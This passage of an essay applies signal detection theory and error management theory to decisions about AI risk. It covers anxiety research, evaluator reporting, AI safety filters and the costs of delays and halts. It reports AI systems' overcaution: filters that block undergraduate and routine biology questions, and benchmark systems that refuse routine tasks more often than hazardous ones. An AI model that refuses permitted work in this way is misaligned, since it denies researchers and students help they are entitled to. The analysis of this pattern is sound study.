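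There is good evidence that people need some capacity for alarm, mainly from what happens to people who cannot feel pain. The evidence that more anxious people live longer is weak and inconsistent. None of these studies can determine the best level of anxiety, and Nesse concedes in *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective* that nobody has the data to do so for the environments in which people evolved.

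### Matching the alarm to the danger

Animals adjust their threshold for alarm with experience. A fixed threshold would serve them badly if some places were more dangerous than others. The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws less and less from a touch that never hurts it, while an attack by a predator makes most animals quicker to flee. Nesse warns that the second kind of adjustment can reinforce itself. Someone who has a panic attack may become more sensitive, as though the danger had been real, which makes another panic attack more likely.

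Salali, Uysal and Bevan (2021), in *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic*, looked for a similar adjustment in people. They surveyed 1,088 people in Britain and 3,935 in Turkey during the first wave of COVID-19. People who were more anxious about the pandemic reported taking more precautions, with correlations of 0.22 in Britain and 0.21 in Turkey. They also thought they were somewhat more likely to catch the virus. These correlations are weak, and the researchers asked about people's current anxiety but about their precautions at the start of the epidemic, so the anxiety may have followed the caution. Oddly, people who rated their own risk higher were barely more careful in Britain (a correlation of 0.05) and no more careful in Turkey (zero).

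An animal should sometimes be less jumpy where there are more predators. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) modelled an animal that uses one unit of energy each turn and finds two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its energy runs out, and it can reproduce once it has stored ten units. As the chance of a predator rose from 5 to 20 percent, the best policy was to require stronger evidence before fleeing. Fleeing uses energy that the animal must later replace by foraging among the same predators, so it mostly postpones the risk.

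The usual rule applies again if the danger is likely to pass soon, because the animal can then feed in safety later, or if fleeing uses up no reserves. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment that fits their model, in which cichlid fish used to a high level of risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues than others did.

### The fox that stops digging

Anxiety disorders are hard to explain if natural selection has tuned anxiety well. Meacham and Bergstrom's *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (2016) cites estimates that 5 to 10 percent of people have pathological anxiety in any given year. The smoke detector principle predicts frequent false alarms in everyone, but it doesn't explain why a minority have far more than the rest.

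Meacham and Bergstrom answer with a fable about a fox that finds one burrow after another. Each burrow holds either a rabbit or a badger. If the fox digs, it gains 1 point for a rabbit and loses 1 point for a badger; if it walks away, it scores nothing. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment, where digging gains half a point on average, and three-quarters in a bad one, where digging loses half a point on average. The fox starts out thinking the two environments are equally likely, and at each step it has a 5 percent chance of dying from other causes.

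Every badger the fox finds triples the odds that the environment is bad, and every rabbit cuts them to a third. After one badger, the fox should put the chance of a bad environment at 75 percent. Digging again would lose it a quarter of a point on average, but it should still dig, because a rabbit might reveal many profitable burrows ahead. Once badgers outnumber rabbits by two, the chance of a bad environment reaches 90 percent, and the fox stops digging because the information is no longer worth the risk. Since it learns about burrows only by digging, its opinion then never changes.

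Under this rule, 11.1 percent of the foxes in the good environment wrongly believe after 20 burrows that it is probably bad, while only 0.2 percent of those in the bad environment wrongly believe that it is probably good. When a quarter of burrows hold badgers, the chance that badgers ever get one ahead of rabbits is 1 in 3. The chance that they ever get two ahead is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 in 9, which accounts for the larger figure because almost all of the foxes that will be this unlucky have been so by the twentieth burrow. A fox in the bad environment can have an equally misleading run of luck, but it keeps digging and soon meets enough badgers to correct its belief.

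These foxes are reasoning correctly, because they follow the best possible rule, as calculated by Meacham and Bergstrom. A more optimistic rule would make fewer foxes stop too early, but foxes would gain less on average. Even under the best rule, one fox in nine ends up too pessimistic and misses out on half a point at every burrow for the rest of its life.

In a second version, the fox can listen before it digs. Badgers are louder than rabbits, much louder in the good environment (a d′ of 4) and only somewhat louder in the bad one (a d′ of 2). In both environments a fifth of burrows hold badgers, and the fox now loses 19 points if it digs up a badger. It should always dig when the noise is below 0.11 on the model's scale of loudness, and never when it is above 0.81. The lower limit is the best threshold for a fox that is certain it is in the bad environment, and the upper limit is the best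 for one that is certain it is in the good environment. Both match the formula for the best threshold. A fox that is in the good environment but is sure it is in the bad one will leave about 41 percent of the rabbits alone, when 5 percent would be right.

Listening makes the errors less lopsided, because the fox learns a little from each noise even when it walks away. After 20 burrows, 8.8 percent of foxes in the good environment wrongly think it is bad, and 4.5 percent in the bad one wrongly think it is good. Some of the pessimists have never met a badger and have only heard an unlucky series of noises.

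The model's inventors call it a fable and don't claim that it explains any specific disorder. It does fit the success of exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they have been avoiding.

### Normal alarms, useful alarms and disorders

The smoke detector principle shows that an alarm system can be working properly and still produce false alarms, so a person who panics in a supermarket may have nothing wrong with their brain. It does not show that their threshold is in the right place, so it is not the general defence of anxiety that people sometimes take it to be. A high share of false alarms is weak evidence of a low threshold, so judging whether the threshold is right would take measurements of the kind that Nesse looked for and could not find.

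The principle also does not make anxiety disorders useful. Nesse writes that disorders "are not adaptations" and bring no net benefit. Natural selection shaped the system that regulates anxiety, and that system can fail. Even a normal false alarm does no good on the occasion when it happens. Nesse, who treated anxious patients for many years, thinks doctors should often block such alarms. In his contribution to *What's Your Law?* (2004), he adds the condition that doctors must be able to anticipate when a real danger will make the response essential.

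### From lions to AI

The arithmetic of the lion example is the break-even rule, which applies to AI as well as to anything else. The appeal to evolution adds the claim that a bias towards false alarms has worked over millions of years, which doesn't apply well to AI.

Natural selection could tune animals' fear of predators because predators remained a threat over many generations. Animals that fled too late left fewer descendants, as did those that fled so often that they went hungry. Meacham and Bergstrom point out that selection can build in the meaning of a cue only if the environment stays much the same for many generations. Nesse describes laboratory-reared monkeys that readily reached across a toy snake for a piece of banana. After watching one video of another monkey frightened by a snake, they developed a lasting fear of snakes, but a similar video with a flower had no comparable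 effect. Human fears are similarly out of date. Nesse thinks people are much too afraid of harmless snakes and not nearly afraid enough of guns, fast driving and electrical wires.

Our ancestors never faced an AI catastrophe, so evolution could not have matched our fear to the risk of one, and the amount of dread people feel about AI is not evidence of how great the danger is. If people are ill-equipped to fear new technology, as the examples of guns and driving suggest, they may well worry too little. But stories about hostile machines could also trigger older fears of enemies and predators, and make people worry too much. We can't tell from evolution which of these errors is larger.

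Selection also balances the two kinds of error fairly, in a sense, because the same animal suffers from both. It loses calories when it flees and there is no threat, and it loses its life when it fails to flee a real one. A company that restricts a model needlessly bears much of the loss itself, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a weapon that the model helped to make. No process like natural selection pushes the company's threshold for restricting a model towards the level that would be best for everyone.

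Trimmer's hungry animal is relevant to proposals to pause AI development. Fleeing helped when the danger was likely to pass, but did little when the animal had to return to the same predators with less energy. Similarly, a pause is worth more if people use the time to reduce the danger, for example by finding better safeguards, than if they resume development later under the same conditions.

The learning trap applies more directly to AI. A company that withholds a harmless model gets no evidence from its release, so it may go on believing the model is dangerous. Capability evaluations, like listening at the burrow, let the company learn something without taking the risk, and retesting a restricted model may reveal a false alarm.

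The other half of the fox result depends on an assumption that might not hold for an AI catastrophe, which is that mistakes are survivable. Careless foxes correct themselves because badgers are "costly but not lethal". In the bad environment, a fox digs up about four burrows on average before it gives up, and loses about 2 points. If badgers killed instead, three-quarters of the foxes that dig in the bad environment would die at their first burrow. Every survivor would have found only rabbits, so no fox would ever learn from a badger. A fox that had dug twice and lived would be correct to put the chance of a bad environment at just 10 percent. Yet if it were in the bad environment, its next dig would still have a 75 percent chance of killing it.

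The fox model therefore gives no reason to expect that overconfidence about irreversible disasters will be rare or brief. A run of safe releases is evidence, but it can't correct an optimist in time the way a painful but survivable accident could. Many of the harms people expect from AI are survivable, including fraud and most cyberattacks. With those, a careless company will probably find out that it was wrong, while an overcautious one may never find out.

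## Should the estimate be biased, or only the decision?

A low threshold for acting and an exaggerated estimate of the danger can both reduce misses, and some psychologists think natural selection has produced both. The difference matters for AI because the person who estimates a danger is often not the person who decides what to do about it.

### Error management theory

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, proposed that if one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful to reproduction than another over evolutionary history, natural selection favoured minds that make the less harmful mistake more often, even if they make more mistakes overall. The smoke detector principle applies similar reasoning to defences such as coughing and panic. Haselton and Buss applied their theory to judgments about other people, where the bias can go in either direction. A man who wrongly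 thinks a woman is attracted to him wastes some time, but one who overlooks her interest loses a chance to have children, so the theory predicts that men overestimate women's interest. A woman who trusts an uncommitted man may have to raise a child alone, so it predicts that women underestimate men's commitment.

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) restated the theory using the threshold formula from signal detection theory. In one of its examples, there are nine sticks for every snake, jumping away from a stick costs 1 unit, and failing to notice a snake costs 50. An animal should then jump whenever the likelihood ratio is above 9/50, or 0.18. At that threshold, the evidence alone favors a stick by more than five to one. Once the animal allows for how common sticks are, a stick is 50 times as likely, so it should jump at a 2 percent chance of a snake. Haselton and Nettle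 describe the threshold as assuming a snake even when a stick is more than five times as likely, which leaves out how common sticks are.

An animal can jump away from a stick without believing that it has seen a snake. But Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, an animal that thinks "almost certainly a stick" and jumps anyway believes that it has seen a snake. Critics of the theory have focused on this point.

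### Sounds that seem to arrive early

Some of the best evidence for a cautious bias in perception itself comes from approaching sounds. Listeners tend to think an unseen approaching object has reached them while it is still some distance away. Neuhoff (2016), in *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds*, tested whether they also misjudge its speed. Eighty people listened through headphones to a simulated object moving at 34 to 56 miles per hour. On average, they estimated its speed at 39.1 miles per hour when it was approaching and 32.2 when it was moving away, although the true speeds were the same. Another 200 people each heard only one direction, so they could not guess the experiment's purpose by comparing the two. Their estimates averaged 36.3 for the approaching object and 27.6 for the receding one.

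The true speeds averaged about 45 miles per hour, so people underestimated the speed of even the approaching sounds. Neuhoff notes that people usually underestimate speed, and he relies only on the comparison between directions. He also cites research in which weaker and less fit people showed a larger bias, as the theory predicts, because they need more time to get out of the way.

Merz, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *No error on the side of safety*, accept that the bias is robust but doubt this explanation. If people hear approaching objects as closer than they are, they should remember the end of a rising tone as louder than it was. Two groups of students, 30 and 32 people, compared the end of a rising or falling tone with a second tone. Neither group remembered the rising tones as ending louder. At high volumes they remembered them as clearly quieter, though the second group did much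 the same with steady tones. People do seem to expect approaching objects too early, but it is less certain that evolution built in this bias as a margin of safety.

### Men, women and speed dates

The theory's best-known example is more doubtful. Haselton and Buss asked 217 students how much sexual interest various behaviours showed, such as smiling at someone at a party. On a scale from 1 to 7, men's ratings averaged 3.70 and women's 3.39. But men gave higher ratings whether the person described was a woman or a man, and the study didn't measure what anyone actually felt.

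Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2019), in *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest*, came closer to measuring it. They arranged 3,850 three-minute speed dates among 1,226 students, who rated their own interest in each partner and guessed the partner's interest in them. With the partner's stated interest held constant, men perceived 0.44 points more interest than women did on a seven-point scale. The gap fell to 0.03 after also controlling for each person's own interest in the partner, openness to casual sex and opinion of their own looks. Of these, own interest mattered most. Both sexes seem to assume that attraction is mutual, and men are attracted more often. *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness* (Samara, Roth and Kret, 2021), a study of 277 speed dates, similarly found that men overestimated interest more than women did only when the men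 were interested themselves.

Women may also understate their interest. *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* (Perilloux and Kurzban, 2015) found that women think other women do this, and that men gave the same ratings even when they had an incentive to be truthful. Perilloux and Kurzban suggest that men may be managing errors "through biased behavior rather than biased beliefs". For example, a man may ask even if he thinks he will probably be turned down. *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* (Obrecht and Agrillo, 2026) reports that many studies have replicated the basic gap between the sexes, including outside Western countries, but that the average age of participants across 83 studies was only 22.9.

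### Accurate beliefs and early action

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, make the general objection that when one kind of error is worse than the other, biased behaviour is justified, but it doesn't require biased beliefs. They imagine the actor George Clooney deciding whether to approach women in a bar. Suppose he knows that 2 percent of women would welcome him, and a missed opportunity is so much worse than a slap that he needs only a 1 percent chance of success. He should approach every woman he meets, and 98 percent of them will slap him. His beliefs are accurate, though an observer might conclude from his behaviour that he greatly overestimates his appeal.

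Haselton and Nettle say that when we hear something approaching, it is better to expect it too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to expect it at the right time and get ready early. An exaggerated estimate may help with one decision but lead to a mistake in another. A pedestrian who knows that a car is six seconds away can step back at once, just like one who thinks it is three seconds away, but the pedestrian with the accurate estimate can also tell whether there is time to pull a child out of the road.

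A biased belief can therefore help only if something prevents people from forming or using accurate ones. Accurate estimates might require too much brain tissue, for example. If a person's estimates of arrival times are bound to be wrong, it is safer for them to be too early than too late. McKay and Efferson think that this is the theory's only new claim and that without it the theory reduces to the ordinary rule of choosing the action with the best average outcome.

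Their objection also makes the theory hard to test, because the same behaviour can come from different beliefs. Someone who acts cautiously may overestimate the probability of danger, overestimate how bad it would be, or be right about both. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment in which people predicted hits and misses in what was effectively a series of coin tosses. The participants predicted streaks, but they may not have held a mistaken belief. Every way of guessing earned the same on average, so even someone who knew the sequence was random had no reason to guess differently.

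In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) distinguish biases in how an animal thinks from biases in the outcomes of its decisions. They argue that biased thinking can be optimal but biased outcomes cannot, and that an evolutionary explanation may need to show how the mechanisms that produce behaviour limit what natural selection can achieve.

In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) reply that such limits are real. People rarely know how likely each kind of mistake is and how much harm it would do, and working out the best response would take mental effort and introduce new errors. A built-in exaggeration may be faster and need less energy. It may also have been easier to evolve, since selection works by small improvements to what an animal already has and can't reach a better design if the steps towards it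 are harmful.

This reply makes it plausible that some human beliefs evolved to be too cautious, but it doesn't give an organisation a reason to adopt such beliefs. A company testing an AI model has weeks rather than seconds to decide, and can write down the probability of danger separately from how bad each mistake would be. Johnson and colleagues themselves warn that biases suited to our evolutionary past may not work well today.

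### Counting caution twice

An organisation that exaggerates its estimates can also count the harm of a missed danger twice. Suppose that missing a dangerous AI model is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so a company should restrict any model with more than about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. An evaluator privately puts one model's chance at 2 percent but, knowing how bad a miss would be, multiplies the odds by 10 and reports 17 percent. The decision-maker compares 17 percent with the 9 percent threshold, which already accounts for how bad a miss would be, and restricts the model.

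Each of them has reasonably allowed for a miss being worse than a false alarm. Together they have acted as if a miss were 100 times (10 × 10) as bad, so they will restrict any model with more than about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If a manager between them adds another factor of 10, the combined ratio becomes 1,000.

The earlier example of 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, shows how much harm this can do. The test again has a d′ of 1.5, a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, and a miss counts as 10.

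| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count caution once | 18.7 | 113 | about 300 |
| Count caution twice | 1.6 | 608 | about 620 |
| Never sound the alarm | 50 | 0 | 500 |

Counting caution twice does more harm here than ignoring the danger. When a miss really is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it raises total harm by a smaller proportion, from about 766 to about 950. The increase is smaller because the company ends up treating nearly every model as dangerous, which is close to the right policy in that case.

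A decision-maker who knows about the exaggeration can undo it by dividing the odds by 10, but then the evaluator gains nothing from it. If the decision-maker wrongly suspects an honest evaluator, the same correction turns an honest estimate of 17 percent into 2 percent and may cause a miss. Johnson and colleagues describe how exaggeration can escalate in courtship. If men become overconfident, women discount their confidence, and men then have to become even more confident.

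An evaluator might exaggerate on purpose if they think the company sets its threshold too high because people outside the company would suffer most of the harm. That could improve a particular decision, but only while nobody notices. It would also mislead anyone who uses the estimate for another purpose, such as a regulator deciding which of several models to inspect first. The evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting their actual estimate of 2 percent and arguing openly for a lower threshold.

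### Scientists who must give a verdict

This division of labour assumes that evaluators can let someone else judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. Many philosophers of science think they can't, because of the argument from inductive risk. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, trace its classic form to a 1953 paper by Richard Rudner. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but their evidence is never conclusive, so they must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of lethal amounts of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

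Heather Douglas revived and extended the argument in 2000. She holds that scientists have a moral duty to consider what will happen if they are wrong, and that this duty applies well before they reach a conclusion. For example, a researcher examining tissue has to decide whether to record a doubtful sample as a malignant tumour, and that decision affects every later calculation.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid these value judgments by stating the uncertainty in their claims. For example, an AI evaluator can report a 15 percent chance that a model could help to make a biological weapon without judging whether that chance is too high.

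Jeffrey's reply deals with the final verdict better than with the choices that Douglas describes. Someone who grades an AI model's laboratory instructions must decide whether a partly correct answer counts as a success, and those grades affect the evaluator's reported probability. Instead of leaning towards danger, the grader can grade as accurately as possible, mark the doubtful answers, and show how much the result would change if all of them counted as successes. The decision-maker then knows how much the result depends on the grader's judgment. Some value judgments remain, such as how much time to spend on doubtful cases, but they affect the result much less than deliberately tilting every grade would.

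Sometimes an evaluator has to answer yes or no. Kaivanto and Steel use signal detection theory to show how the answer should depend on the costs of misses and false alarms. They also criticise the philosophical debate for largely ignoring base rates. Their main example is a tuberculosis test with a d′ of 1, where missing a case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Population | Share with tuberculosis | Best false-alarm rate | Best hit rate |
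|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 2% | 14% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 78% | 96% |

The test and the cost ratio are the same in every row. A doctor who knew only that a missed case was 400 times as bad as a false alarm might choose a very low threshold everywhere. That would be a serious mistake in the United States, where healthy people outnumber those with the disease by about 2,000 to 1. An AI evaluator who lowers a threshold only because a catastrophe would be terrible makes the same mistake, and can't easily correct it because nobody knows the base rate of dangerous models.

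### What evaluators should report

Evaluators should therefore report their honest probability of danger and how uncertain they are about it, and decision-makers should apply the low threshold. Suppose an evaluator thinks the chance is between 1 and 20 percent, with an average of 6. The decision-maker should compare the 6 percent with the break-even probability, because using the 20 and also setting a low threshold would count the same caution twice.

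If evaluators expect that a determined attacker would get somewhat better results from a model than they did, they should raise their estimate by the difference they expect. That corrects a known weakness in the test, whereas doubling the difference to be safe would be exaggeration.

If the evaluator must give a yes-or-no verdict, someone responsible for the consequences should specify how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the evaluator should publish that number with the verdict. Anyone who relies on the verdict can then see that it already allows for the greater harm of a miss.

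Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 keeps the estimate separate from the decision in its detailed discussion, but not in its more firmly worded summary. A regulator who read only the summary could mistake a cautious decision for a confident finding, and then add a safety margin to a decision that already includes one.

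## What do false alarms and misses about AI cost?

A cost ratio requires estimates for both false alarms and misses, but most of the available figures for AI concern false alarms. Companies can count the requests they block and the weeks they lose. Nobody has measured the cost of a catastrophic miss because, as far as anyone knows, there hasn't been one. The cost of a false alarm also varies greatly with the response, from another round of tests to a halt in development.

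### Testing and filtering

More testing is usually the cheapest response to a warning. If the model turns out to be safe, the developer has lost some staff time and perhaps a few weeks of sales, but it has learned something from the tests.

False alarms from filters do more harm, and they harm particular people. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it expected many false alarms but thought a miss could be catastrophic. Without such a broad filter, it would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. A weaker model answered the blocked questions, so users lost only the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which may be nothing for a simple question.

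Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that at least 95 percent of sessions ran without such a switch. Biologists might trigger the filter much more often than the average user. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, written by an anonymous biologist, complained that the filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and argued that such broad limits could hold back new treatments.

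In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85 percent. It checked that the new version still "generally" caught harmful requests but gave no figure for misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better detection and how much from a higher threshold for diverting questions. Professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that many biology and cybersecurity questions still go to weaker models, though teams doing legitimate work can apply for looser filters.

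The most detailed figures come from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). It tested 16 combinations of AI model and software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. In one fictional task, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is a toxin. Refusal rates ranged across systems from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones.

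Nearly every system refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, so their discriminability on this set of tasks was below zero. Systems that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones (correlation 0.91), as one would expect if they differed mainly in their thresholds. Most refusals came from filters that reacted to the wording of a request before the model had reasoned about it.

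The test was deliberately hard on the filters. Its hazardous tasks avoided obvious danger words, while its routine tasks were full of words like "pathogen". Filters would probably do better against careless attackers, but skilled attackers are the most likely to make a weapon. The results suggest that lowering the threshold on filters like these would burden many biologists and add little protection.

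Better information about the user could help more. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) points out that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. A filter that checks only the question cannot separate those cases at any threshold. Wybitul proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users, which would reduce both false alarms and misses if the verification worked.

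The harm done when a filter misses a dangerous request is much less certain. *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of tests covering 19 models, treats it as an open question whether cautious filters prevent serious harm or mainly obstruct research. Marshall and eight co-authors (2026) found that some models freely give out high-risk biological information that others withhold. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, missing the request adds little harm.

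Filters can also make later errors more likely by interfering with evaluations. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the model refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

### Restricting, delaying and halting

A developer can also limit who can use a model. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic first offered Mythos to about 40 organisations for defensive cybersecurity. This limit gives defenders time to repair their software if the alarm about the model is true, but a false alarm leaves everyone else without a useful product.

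The US government caused a broader interruption on June 12, 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile users could get around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could do everything that had raised the alarm. That would make the alarm false, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. General access returned on July 1, after 19 days, but Anthropic also added a filter that blocks more harmless coding requests, so some disruption continued after the suspension.

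Delays can also come earlier, during training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports a disclosure in the company's share prospectus. The prospectus doesn't estimate what the delay cost. For a sense of scale, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day.

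If development halted, existing models would stay on sale, so the first losses would be delayed improvements and idle equipment. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, but these are costs to a company. No one has a reliable figure for society's loss, which could be smaller, since customers can turn to rivals, or much larger, if a long industry-wide halt delayed important medicines.

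### One danger, several cost ratios

A cost ratio depends on both the danger and the response, because responses differ in their cost and in how much harm they prevent. In a hypothetical example, a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm if nobody responded.

| Response | Cost of responding | Harm averted if the danger is real | Break-even probability | Break-even for moving up from the row above |
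|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Long delay | 20 | 700 | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Halt | 200 | 950 | 21% | 72% |

If the chance of danger is 5 percent, a long delay is better than doing nothing but worse than the filter, which averts most of the same harm at a twentieth of the cost. The delay averts 200 more units of harm than the filter but costs 19 more, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 9.5 percent. A correct argument that a halt would be better than carrying on as before is therefore not enough to show that a halt is the best response.

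People who disagree about whether an alarm is "justified" may therefore agree about the probability and have different responses in mind.

### Restrict, permit, or wait and monitor

Kaivanto uses this dependence on the response to clarify an old dispute about new technology. Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, which governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions drop the requirement that measures be cost-effective. The strongest would forbid an activity until evidence shows that the damage "will not occur", which Kaivanto notes is a higher standard of proof than any that courts use.

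Industry groups in Europe responded with an innovation principle. Under its weak form, governments should take full account of how a regulation would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the two weak principles are compatible. One draws attention to the losses from misses and the other to the losses from false alarms, and the threshold formula requires both.

In his model, a regulator should restrict a technology straight away if the best threshold is so low that practically any test result would set off the alarm. It should permit the technology straight away if the best threshold is so high that practically no result would. Between these extremes, the evidence can still change the decision, and he recommends waiting and monitoring. (The mathematics implies only that the regulator should let the test decide. Waiting is a further step, which makes sense if better evidence is on its way.)

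Kaivanto illustrates "practically any" with a margin of 0.004, so the hit and false-alarm rates are either both within about 0.4 percentage points of 100 percent or both that close to zero. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of models are dangerous, that margin gives these ranges for the cost ratio.

| Discriminability (d′) | Permit at once | Let the evidence decide | Restrict at once |
|---|---|---|---|
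| 1.5 | Below 0.12 | 0.12 to 3,100 | Above 3,100 |
| 0.5 | Below 4.4 | 4.4 to 81 | Above 81 |
| 0 | Below 19 | Never | Above 19 |

As the test gets worse, the middle range shrinks, and at a d′ of zero it disappears. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why the public debate is so polarised. People who don't trust the science behave as though d′ were zero, so test results don't change their minds. Those who think misses are worse want AI shut down, and those who think false alarms are worse want every restriction lifted.

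The model also supports using regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product for a limited time and on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision. These limits keep the harm from false alarms and misses tolerable while people learn more about the risks.

Kaivanto doesn't think his model can be used for general-purpose AI, however. A regulator can list what might go wrong with software that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose system has an open-ended range of uses, includes careless and malicious people among its users, and can spread across borders. He argues that no one can list all the errors, so no one can credibly estimate what they would cost.

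This is a strong objection to calculating a single cost ratio for releasing a general-purpose model, but it is weaker for narrower decisions, such as whether to filter questions about dangerous viruses. In those cases, the danger and the response are specific, and the people who lose from false alarms are fairly easy to identify. A rough estimate of the cost ratio may be enough, since doubling it moves the threshold only a little. But making decisions one by one can still leave out a danger that nobody thought to list, and opposing interest groups will contest the estimates, as Kaivanto acknowledges.

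### Is the cost of a miss unbounded?

Some people would refuse to weigh false alarms against misses because a sufficiently dangerous AI could cause human extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that even Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If extinction is infinitely bad, the cost ratio is infinite and the break-even probability is zero, so any chance of extinction justifies the alarm. No test can reduce that chance to exactly zero, so testing is pointless because the alarm would sound whatever the result.

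Kaivanto replies that the costs must be finite for the decision to be rational in the usual sense. An infinite cost violates the continuity axiom of decision theory, which roughly requires that even a terrible outcome be worth risking for a real benefit if its probability is small enough. People accept a tiny chance of death whenever they cross a road to buy something. Someone who refuses every such trade holds what psychologists call a protected value, and can't use a cost ratio to compare policies.

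Finite costs can still be very large. Suppose each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, so that extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. If a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, the average harm is $800 trillion. If a halt would cost $8 trillion and eliminate the risk, the cost ratio is 99. That is close to the ratio of 100 in the earlier example, where even a mediocre test reduced total harm by a fifth.

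This reply is weaker when the harm is finite but very large. Someone who also counts future generations might multiply the harm by 10,000, which raises the ratio to about a million. With a d′ of 1.5, the best threshold is then about −6.5, and only one safe model in 25 billion would score low enough to pass, so testing is as pointless as before. Most safe models would pass only if the test had a d′ of about 4.7 or more, and even a d′ of 3 is rare.

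A better answer is competing risks, meaning that acting to prevent one danger can create another. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes contributed to global warming, and some proved toxic to laboratory animals. A halt in AI development could also have dangerous side effects, for instance if less careful developers took the lead.

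Suppose extinction is so bad that nothing else matters, and that a dangerous model brings a 10 percent chance of it. A halt would reduce that chance only to 8 percent, because other developers would carry on. If the model is safe, a halt would add 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk by helping those developers get ahead. A miss therefore adds 2 percentage points of risk and a false alarm adds 0.1, so a miss is 20 times as bad, and the break-even probability is about 5 percent. Treating extinction as even worse wouldn't change this result, because it would scale both harms equally.

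These numbers are invented, and the real ones are in dispute. Someone who thinks a worldwide halt would be well enforced and would add no risk of extinction can keep the original argument. But they now have to defend their view of how the halt would work, and the size of the catastrophe is not evidence for that view.

The remaining reply is that keeping options open has value. Kaivanto draws on Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that postponing the development of a wilderness can be worthwhile if people will soon know more about its value. Once someone has built on the land, the new knowledge comes too late. Publishing the weights of an AI model (the numbers needed to run it) is similar, because nobody can recall the copies.

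Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. A miss causes a loss of 100 units, and permanently withholding a safe model causes a loss of 10. The expected loss is 5 units from releasing the model now and 9.5 from never releasing it. If a delay causes a loss of 1 unit but allows time for a test with a d′ of 1.5, errors after the test add about 3 units on average. The expected loss from waiting is then about 4 units, lower than for either alternative. If the delay caused a loss of more than 2 units, releasing the model now would be better.

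Option value therefore supports delays that people use to learn about the danger, but not sounding the alarm regardless of the evidence. It can also count against a halt, because if the danger turns out to be absent, a company may be unable to rehire the researchers it dismissed, and a country may be unable to regain its lead.

### When the response is the disaster

During the Cold War, responding to a false alarm could have killed hundreds of millions of people, whereas comparisons with smoke detectors assume that a false alarm is a nuisance. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off before officers confirmed that satellites and radars had detected nothing. In June 1980,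 a faulty computer chip twice produced reports of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

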